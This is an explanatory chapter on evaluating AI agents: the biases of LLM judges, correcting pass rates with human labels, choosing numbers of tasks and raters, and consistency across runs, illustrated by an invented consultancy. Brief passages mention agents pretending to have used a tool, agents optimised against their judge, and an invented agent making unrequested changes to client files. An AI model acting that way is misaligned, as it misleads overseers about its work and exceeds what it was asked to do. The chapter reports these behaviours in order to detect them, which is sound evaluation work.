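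The same judge may give different verdicts on the same memo, so evaluators often run it several times and take the majority. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models score emotional-support conversations. Scores varied about 15 times as much between judges from different model families as between two runs of the same judge. Evaluators therefore need a panel of different models to find out whether a score depends on the choice of judge.

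### Order, length and family

When a judge compares two memos, their order can affect its choice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models by showing them pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge without order bias would choose the answer in first position half the time.

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
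| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most consistent judges when the test was repeated. Consistency does not rule out order bias, since a judge that always chose the first memo would be perfectly consistent. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same memo wins twice.

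The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually recognised when the longer answer was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read images and found that lengthening an answer without changing its meaning affected them more than changing the order did. A correlation across ordinary answers can miss this effect, since some of those answers are longer because they contain more. The consultancy can test for it by padding 20 memos with empty sentences and checking whether their scores rise.

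Language models also tend to favour their own answers when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Differences in answer quality can't explain this gap, because the judges were ranking the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the worst.

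Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The main test hid them and still found it, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. The models may recognise their own style, or may judge answers by the same standards they use to write them. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Precise criteria don't remove a judge's bias towards its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the answer. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Panels of judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

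How much a judge favours its own model family depends on the judge and the task. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that judges favoured their own family in ratings of health advice in Indian languages. The safest choice is a judge from a company whose models none of the agents use. If agent A runs on a Claude model and agent B on a GPT model, the consultancy can use a judge from Google or an open model from another developer.

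### RAND's test of simple and elaborate judges

Developers have invented many ways to improve a judge, and most of them add steps. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), published by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compares five methods.

The simplest method puts the instructions, the rubric and the work into one prompt and asks for a score. The other four change the rubric or the procedure:

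- A model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it (metaprompting).
- The judge checks each item on a list in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- A model divides the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights.
- A program called DSPy tries out many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error.

The researchers tested these methods on work that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and 70 records of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives the average difference between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. On the essays' scale from 1 to 6, an error of 20% is one point.

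| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Items checked separately | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria and subcriteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimised by DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simple prompt had the smallest error on three of the four tasks and nearly tied for the smallest on essays. Smaller models sometimes did better when they checked items separately, which reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%.

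RAND's summary says that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This was relative to two weaker judges, an older model trained for grading and the small GPT-4.1 nano, which also used a single rubric, so it does not measure the advantage of simple methods over elaborate ones. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to DSPy and the weighted criteria, because the researchers tuned both on examples that models had written and graded. Both might have done better if tuned on real work graded by humans. All five judges were older, non-reasoning models.

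Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, which took about five hours and cost $300 per person. GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19, and its scores were 3 percentage points closer to the experts' scores. On the biology answers, three research assistants took four hours each, at $240 per person, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. Its average error was again slightly smaller, but the difference could be due to chance. With only three people per task, these results are preliminary. The costs also exclude the expert grades that the researchers needed to check GPT-4.1's accuracy.

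### Checking single criteria in agent work

RAND's scores cover a whole piece of work, but a developer who wants to know what to fix needs reliable verdicts on single criteria. The evidence for each verdict may be spread across a long report or trajectory. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench to test how reliably language models give these verdicts.

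The dataset has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and one piece of agent work. In 1,615 cases the work is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. Labelling took about 500 hours in all.

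Each accuracy figure below is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work failed. A judge that passed everything would therefore score 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| People, before settling disagreements | 94.5% | 90.5% |

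The best judges came close to human accuracy on both kinds of work, although a different model was best on each. But a judge that is right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four of the consultancy's pass conditions right on only 66% of memos. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify from the evidence. A judge would probably do worse on a question such as whether a memo is persuasive.

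Evaluators can save money by asking about several criteria in one call. This made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding trajectories every model tested was less accurate when a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten percentage points. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers as votes improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes.

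RAND's judge did better on the agents' DNA orders with the whole rubric in one prompt, so separate calls aren't always better. The two studies used different rubrics and models. The consultancy can find out which method works better for its own memos by trying both on a few dozen that people have already judged.

### Generous and strict judges

Some judges make most of their mistakes in one direction. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on faulty Python programs written by school pupils. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If most of the feedback had been correct, their overall accuracy would have looked high.

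In RuVerBench, whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on the model and the type of work. When checking coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were too lenient and passed criteria that the report had only partly met, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

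Whether a judge counts as generous also depends on who sets the standard. Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts assess research plans, and the experts usually marked a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. RuVerBench would have counted that leniency as a mistake. The researchers also gave their model grader a stricter rule during training, under which a criterion failed if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven guidelines, for instance by being vague. A panel of three models that graded with the same guidelines as the experts still agreed with them only weakly (a kappa of 0.297), though that figure doesn't show which side was stricter.

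The consultancy should therefore decide how to grade partly met criteria before it tests a judge. For example, one criterion requires a memo to name a development that would change the advice. If a memo says only "unless conditions change", one partner might accept it and another might not. The partners have to settle this and put the example in the judge's prompt. They should then record how often the judge passes bad work and how often it fails good work.

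### Why judges can agree with one another but not with people

Several judges can give a memo the same score and all be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether agreement between judges is a sign that their scores are right, using 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models scored every answer on three qualities. Task quality measured whether the answer met requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers treated the other two, acceptable language and freedom from invented content, as subjective. The table shows average correlations.

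| Quality | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge's share of the human level | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 |

On the two subjective qualities, the model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. They seem to have shared a standard that people didn't use, possibly because developers train models on similar texts and by similar methods. For example, three judges might all reward a memo for tidy headings and a confident tone, while clients care whether they can act on it.

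A shared standard also limits how much a panel of judges can reduce errors. Suppose each of three judges misjudges 20% of the memos. If their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on 10.4% of the memos. If all three misjudge the same memos, they agree every time and the majority verdict is still wrong on 20%.

Averaging the scores of two judges was enough to match a single person on task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of these judges would match a person on the subjective qualities. The study covers chatbot answers rather than agent work, and raters could verify only one of the qualities. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4, are old, so newer models may do better.

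Panels of judge models look more promising for criteria with a right answer. In RuVerBench, the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories, so a majority vote could often correct a single judge's mistake.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing work can correct its overall pass rate with simple arithmetic. Suppose the consultancy's judge passes 60% of 1,000 memos from one agent. The firm randomly selects another 200 of that agent's memos, from the same mix of requests, and has people judge them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

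| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People reject | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judge passes 90% of the memos people accept and 30% of those they reject. If q is the share of the 1,000 memos that people would accept, the judge's pass rate should be:

0.60 = 0.90 × q + 0.30 × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the corrected rate:

q = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

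So people would accept about 50% of the memos, not 60%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, because all three rates are estimates and dividing by 0.60 magnifies their errors. The margin is wider for a judge that is worse at distinguishing good work from bad. If a judge passed 96% of good memos and 75% of bad ones, roughly the rates Ahmed and colleagues found, the divisor would be 0.21, and an error of one point in the judge's overall pass rate would shift the corrected rate by almost five points.

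In this example, the formula is a poor use of the human labels. People accepted 100 of the 200 randomly chosen memos, which already gives an estimate of 50% with a margin of about 7 points. The formula is more useful when the labelled memos don't contain the usual proportions of good and bad work. For instance, the firm could label 100 memos that clients had kept and 100 that they had sent back, provided these were typical of good and bad memos.

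### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a better method when the labelled memos are a random sample. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the 1,000 + (people's rate on the 200 − judge's rate on the 200)

In the example, this is 60% + (50% − 60%) = 50%. The method doesn't assume the judge is accurate. If the judge is too generous by the same amount on both sets, the subtraction removes the excess. A judge that makes many mistakes only widens the margin of error.

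The margin depends on how much the judge's verdicts vary across the 1,000 memos and how much the differences vary across the 200. Here the two variances are 0.24 and 0.19, so the standard error is:

√(0.24 / 1,000 + 0.19 / 200) = 0.034

That gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human labels alone. The judge's thousand verdicts add almost no precision because the judge disagrees with the human labels on 40 of the 200 memos.

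A refined version multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight that depends on how well its verdicts predict people's. The best weight here is about 0.52, which reduces the margin to 5.7 points, as much as labelling about 90 more memos by hand would. A more accurate judge, which passed 95% of good memos and 5% of bad ones, would bring the margin to 4.4 points even without the weight. The firm would need 500 human labels to get that margin without a judge.

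### When the correction fails

Both methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new memos as on the labelled ones. A new agent can break that assumption. Suppose agent E writes so confidently that the judge passes 95% of its good memos and 60% of its bad ones. If people would accept 40% of E's memos, the judge passes 74%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 73%. Subtracting the old difference of ten points gives 64%. Both corrected figures are far above the 40% that people would accept.

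Such changes are likely because judges' verdicts depend on who wrote the work. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that models' verdicts on French medical answers were sensitive to which model had written them. Verdicts also depend on the writer when a judge prefers work from its own model family, and an agent trained against the judge is an extreme case of this dependence.

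A change in the mix of tasks can distort the corrected pass rate just as much. Suppose the judge passes 20% of bad market updates and 60% of bad lease memos, and the labelled sample was mostly market updates, so the judge passed 30% of all the bad work in it. The firm then tests the agent on leases alone. If half the lease memos are good and the judge passes 90% of those, it passes 75% overall. A correction based on the old 30% rate leaves that figure at 75%, although only 50% of the memos are good. Norman and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rankings also vary by task. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, ranked fifth of 21 judges on one set of comparisons and 20th on another.

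To fix this, the firm should label a new random sample for each agent, and enough memos of each important type to see whether the judge's errors differ by type. It should do the same whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. If it can't afford new labels, it should report the uncorrected pass rate and state that it reflects only the judge's ratings.

### Whether people can be replaced

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that subjective qualities still need ratings from several people, because neither larger panels of model judges nor extra training closed the gap between the judges' ratings and people's. In their tests on health advice, training the judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale and changed many of their scores, but very little of that change was toward people's ratings.

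Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are too inconsistent to be the standard for evaluating a judge. They estimate that the correlation between human raters on emotional support is about 0.45, and argue that a judge cannot agree with the raters much more closely than they agree with each other. They propose trusting a panel of judges if judges from different model families agree, other judges reproduce the panel's findings, and the panel ranks older and newer models in an order already known from other evidence. Using their panel, they found that GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when it wasn't appropriate, although its average score was almost the same. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem reversed the decline.

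This is a useful result, but judges that share a blind spot could pass the first two of those tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores correlated with human ratings of real support conversations at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

A judge can also agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose each person's score combines a view that all raters share with some personal variation, and two people's scores correlate at 0.36, as they did for acceptable language. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with each person at √0.36 = 0.60, because it would have no personal variation of its own. Disagreement among people prevents a judge from reaching 1, but it doesn't explain why the actual judges reached only 0.21, which is lower than the correlation between two people.

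The reply is stronger when people disagree, as the partners and clients did about memo length, but a model judge can't settle that dispute either.

The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a division of labour in which experts decide what information matters for each request and a model searches large amounts of AI output for it. The bakery's finance director might say she needs the total cost over five years and the terms for leaving the lease early. The model can check every draft for both, but only she can report whether a memo that includes them still leaves her unsure what to do.

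## How many tasks and raters are enough

If the invented consultancy repeated its first test with 30 different requests and different raters, agent A would probably not produce exactly 24 usable memos again. Before acting on a score, the firm has to estimate how much the score would change if it repeated the test this way. It can then work out whether more requests, more raters or more runs of the agent would reduce the uncertainty most.

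### Four sources of variation

Some requests are harder than others, and the firm has tested only a few. The agent may write a good memo on one run and a poor one on the next. Raters differ in severity, and a rater can also be unusually harsh or generous about one task.

| Memo | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market update | 8 | 6 |
| Expansion advice | 7 | 5 |
| Lease | 7 | 2 |

Rater 2 is two points harsher on the first two memos, which suggests that rater 2 is harsher in general. On the lease memo the gap is five points. The extra three points may arise because rater 2 judges this kind of task differently, for example as a lawyer, or because rater 2 misread a clause. The firm can check by asking rater 2 to mark the same memo again later. To see how much the score varies between runs, it can have A write the memo again.

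Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, separates these sources across a whole set of scores. The evaluator first has several raters mark the same tasks and estimates the variance that each source contributes. Those estimates then predict how precise other designs would be. If every rater marks every task once, the variance of the agent's average score is:

task variance / tasks + rater variance / raters + remaining variance / (tasks × raters)

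The remaining variance includes both rating mistakes and each rater's tendency to be harsher or more lenient on particular tasks. With one run per task, the task variance also includes variation between runs. Adding tasks reduces the task variance and the remaining variance but not the rater variance, so even 1,000 tasks can't make up for having a single harsh rater.

Whether the first term belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's 2026 guidance, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for the second because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The consultancy wants to know about performance on next year's requests, so it needs the wider margin.

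### Dividing 150 ratings

To compare A with B, the firm can ask a rater to score both memos for a request from 0 to 1 and subtract one score from the other. Suppose the true difference between the agents varies from request to request with a variance of 0.04, and the noise in a single rating of that difference has a variance of 0.12. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured average difference and the true one, is:

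√(0.04 / tasks + 0.12 / ratings)

The firm can afford 150 ratings. The 95% margin in the table is 1.96 standard errors.

| Design | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 5 raters each | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| 50 tasks, 3 raters each | 0.040 | 0.078 |
| 150 tasks, 1 rater each | 0.033 | 0.064 |

All three designs have 150 ratings, so rating noise adds the same amount of error to each, and only the error from variation between tasks changes. With 30 tasks, the standard error would be 0.037 even with unlimited raters.

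This comparison treats extra tasks as free. If they cost money, the best number of raters per task is:

√((cost of a task / cost of a rating) × (0.12 / 0.04))

The best number of raters per task is three when preparing the task and running both agents on it costs three times as much as a rating, and six when it costs twelve times as much. The consultancy takes its requests from its own files, so each one costs little to prepare and one or two raters per request are enough. A benchmark that pays professionals to write every task may need more.

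### When one rater per task is too few

The formula assumes that errors in different ratings are unrelated, which is false if a few people do all the rating and each has a lasting preference for one agent's style. Suppose the variance of these preferences between raters is 0.01. If three raters share the 150 tasks, the standard error rises from 0.033 to 0.066, but with 15 raters it rises only to 0.042. The best remedy is to recruit more raters. If the firm can't, all three should rate some of the same tasks, so that it can at least see how much their preferences differ.

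The same problem limits model judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 verdicts by nine judge models on AI systems' answers, and estimated how much of the variation in the systems' average scores reflects real differences between them. On MT-Bench, a common chatbot test, this share could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge, however many questions it scored. Counting only the six current judges raised the limit to 0.80. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit was 0.99, though that result comes from only 11 systems.

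Differences in how strictly raters score matter most when the raters change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 recordings of an agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored recordings from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Because the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the raw average hardly moved from March to August, even though scores adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

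A single correction for severity would not have been enough, because the stricter reviewer was much harsher about delays but barely harsher about the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in severity between raters accounted for 27–33% of the variation in practitioners' ratings. The consultancy avoids most of this problem when one rater scores both memos for a request, but not when it compares this year's scores with last year's.

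More raters per task also help when the evaluator wants to measure disagreement itself. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated two models that predict people's verdicts, with 30% of one model's responses randomly altered. The simulation used 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. A measure that compared the full spread of opinion could distinguish the models with 1,000 ratings (ten conversations with 100 raters each). A measure that used only the most common verdict needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. The table above concerns the average difference between two agents, so neither result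 contradicts it.

### What 220 tasks can settle

GDPval's public set has 220 tasks. With one attempt per task, one rater per attempt and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) = 0.034. A measured win rate of 50% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of ±6.6 percentage points, or about 43% to 57%.

Suppose a leaderboard lists one agent at 52% and another at 48%. If their results are unrelated, the margin of error on that 4-point gap is 9.3 points. If they tend to win on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin is still 6.6 points. Both margins are larger than the gap, so the agents' order on the leaderboard is weak evidence about which is better.

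Evaluators can calculate how many judgements they need before collecting any. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a 90% chance of detecting a preference between two models requires about 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)² judgements, not counting ties. Detecting a true win rate of 56% therefore takes about 731 judgements. By this formula, 220 judgements can reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more, so finding no clear winner in a test of that size doesn't show that two agents are equally good.

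When the consultancy compared 16 pairs of usable memos, raters preferred B's memo in 11. If B's true win rate is the observed 69%, the consultancy needs about 75 pairs to confirm that raters prefer B. If the true rate is 60%, it needs 263.

Many published improvements are smaller than the tests can detect. Anand collected 60 improvements that model judges had scored on numerical scales, and the median was 0.28 points when converted to a 0-to-5 scale. The smallest difference the study's four question sets could detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Most of the 60 improvements were measured on other tests, which may be more precise, but all 17 measured on MT-Bench were below its measured detection limit.

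### Using the same tasks for both agents

In a paired design, both agents do the same tasks and the evaluator analyses the difference between them on each task. The variance of 0.04 assumed earlier depends on this pairing. Suppose each agent's quality varies between requests with a variance of 0.10, and the two agents' quality has a correlation of 0.8 because hard requests are hard for both. The variance of the difference is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.04. If each agent had different requests, it would be 0.20. Even if rating noise stayed the same, the firm would need 300 requests per agent to match the precision of 150 shared ones.

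For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeded. In the firm's first test, A alone succeeded on eight requests and B alone on four. Twelve fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. Pairing didn't improve precision here, because both agents succeeded on 16 requests, the number expected if their results were unrelated.

The same reasoning applies to the Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of the 240 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Even if Opus completed the same 15 projects and five more, a five-to-nothing split happens by chance one time in 16. Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects, and its lead over Opus is more secure. Even in the least favourable case, where none of those 38 were among Opus's 20, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 40.

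### Why intervals are often too narrow

Five ratings of the same memo are not independent evidence about the agent, because all five depend on whether that request happened to suit the agent. If the firm treated the 150 ratings in the 30-task design as independent, it would calculate a standard error of √(0.16 / 150) = 0.033 instead of the correct 0.046, and its interval would be about 30% too narrow.

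Resampling by task avoids this mistake. The firm draws 30 tasks at random from its 30, with repeats allowed, and keeps every rating of both agents for each task drawn. It calculates the difference between the agents, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) resampled its 480 banking, consulting and law tasks this way. The top two agents scored 24.0% and 23.0%, and paired tests showed no significant difference between them.

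If the claim also extends to other raters, the firm has to resample raters as well as tasks. In each resample, it multiplies the number of times a rating's task was drawn by the number of times its rater was drawn, and counts the rating that many times. Each rater therefore needs a permanent anonymous code. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations with toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell two models apart by accuracy when the analysis ignored who had rated what. That number rose to 2,500 when the analysis kept the groups of raters together.

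Resampling works poorly with three or four raters, but the evaluator can still leave out each rater in turn and recompute the result. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a 1.35-point advantage for the AI across 58 simulated cases with four raters. Leaving out one rater at a time gave advantages between 1.10 and 1.60, so no single rater had produced the result. This check can't detect a preference that all four raters share.

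### Spending the budget after a small trial

The variances of 0.04 and 0.12 are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real values. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small trial that varies every factor likely to affect the score. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%.

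Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Repeated calls to one judge usually improve reliability less than calls spread over different models and prompts. In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), five calls to the same judge raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Estimates from a small trial can also be imprecise. With only three judge models in the same example, the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

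### Agents that fail one run in five

Suppose agents F and G both produce usable memos 80% of the time. F fails every time on a fifth of the requests, all of them leases, and never fails on the rest. G has a 20% chance of failing on any request. A test with one run per request would score both at about 80%, but the firm could avoid F's failures by not giving it leases, whereas it can't predict when G will fail. G has only a 33% chance of producing five usable memos in a row.

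Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this consistency separately from the average. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. F scores 1 and G scores 0.36. Reliability in their paper also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Across the 15 models they tested, it improved much less than accuracy did.

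Two other common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the rest, and pass^k suits work that nobody checks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) report both for tasks that programs mostly score. A model judge scores Vidgen and colleagues' tasks using rubrics.

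| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Average run succeeds | Every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software repairs | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, professional work | 8 | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, business workflows | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3, business workflows | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by nine points in average success rate but by 30 points in the share of tasks they complete on every run. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never complete a task 20 times in a row, so its failures must be concentrated on certain tasks, as F's are.

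The overall score varies between runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between an agent's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple chance calculations predict, especially for agents.

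Extra runs, like extra raters, are a slow way to make an average more precise, but only repeated runs can reveal an agent like G. Three runs are too few, since G would get all three right on 51% of requests. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing G fail at least once on a given request. The consultancy could run a handful of its riskiest requests 14 times each. Some verdicts will change between runs because of the rater rather than the agent, and the consultancy can estimate roughly how many from the memos that raters mark twice.

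### What a report should disclose

Readers often can't check any of this. In Anand's audit of papers that compared AI systems using a judge, fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A report should include at least the following:

- the number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the claim extends beyond them
- the model version, the harness, the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, the best run or success on every run
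- the number of raters, their background, how many rated each task, and how much their tasks overlapped
- for a model judge, its version and prompt, and how it compared with human raters
- the margin of error, and whether it allows for tasks, runs and raters
- for a comparison, how many tasks each agent won and how many were ties
- the smallest difference the evaluation could reliably detect
- failed runs, missing ratings and anything the evaluator excluded
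- the individual ratings with anonymous rater codes, or the reason for withholding them

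## Measuring the agent in real work

More tasks and raters make a score more precise, but the score still describes only the finished memo. The invented consultancy also pays for the time its staff spend answering an agent's questions, checking its sources and repairing its drafts, and that time is wasted if the client never uses the memo. To measure staff time and whether clients use the memos, the firm has to follow its agents through a period of ordinary work.

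### What a finished memo hides

| Hidden part | Measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | When a request lacks a decisive fact, how often the agent asks for it; number of needless questions | An agent that never asks saves time at first but may be guessing |
| Human correction | Active minutes from opening the draft to approving it, with checking and rewriting timed separately | A short time may mean that nobody checked |
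| Handover | Minutes spent passing the memo on, and questions the next person has to ask | A colleague who knows the client asks fewer questions |
| Side effects | Changes outside the memo that nobody requested, and the time needed to undo them | People miss changes unless they compare files and mailboxes before and after |
| Use | Share of memos that clients rely on for a decision within 60 days | A client may drop a project for unrelated reasons |

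Suppose the firm assigns its next 80 requests at random, 40 to agent A and 40 to agent B, and a partner handles every draft. The figures are invented.

| Average per memo | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the agent's questions | 5 min | 15 min |
| Checking | 60 min | 110 min |
| Rewriting | 50 min | 25 min |
| Handing the memo over to the account manager | 10 min | 20 min |
| **Total human time** | **125 min** | **170 min** |
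| Unrequested changes to client files, all memos | 2 | 0 |
| Memos that clients used | 34 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Raters who see only the drafts prefer B's, and B's drafts need half as much rewriting. But B combines several sources into one figure without giving page numbers, so the partner has to reconstruct each calculation. The extra 45 minutes per memo add up to 450 hours a year, or €67,500 if a partner's hour costs €150. B is the worse choice unless the improvement in its drafts is worth more than about €112 per memo to the firm. The firm could first ask B's developer to add page numbers, which might remove most of the extra time. A's two unrequested changes each misplaced files that took a few minutes to restore, but the firm should find out why this happened before it lets A send email.

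Completion times don't show whether an agent is pleasant or exhausting to work with. For *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration in long workflows, professionals rated individual steps for output quality and collaboration. The two ratings were correlated, perhaps because people remember the process more favorably when the result is good. Sixty percent of the steps received the top rating of 5, which makes it hard to distinguish good agents from very good ones. More specific questions, such as whether the person had to repeat an instruction, would probably distinguish them better.

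### Scoring the route as well as the result

Anthropic advises grading an agent's result rather than the steps it took, which avoids penalizing agents for valid solutions nobody foresaw. But *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that critical fields such as medicine and law need to grade both. An agent can reach a right answer after skipping a required check, relying on outdated memory or pretending to have used a tool.

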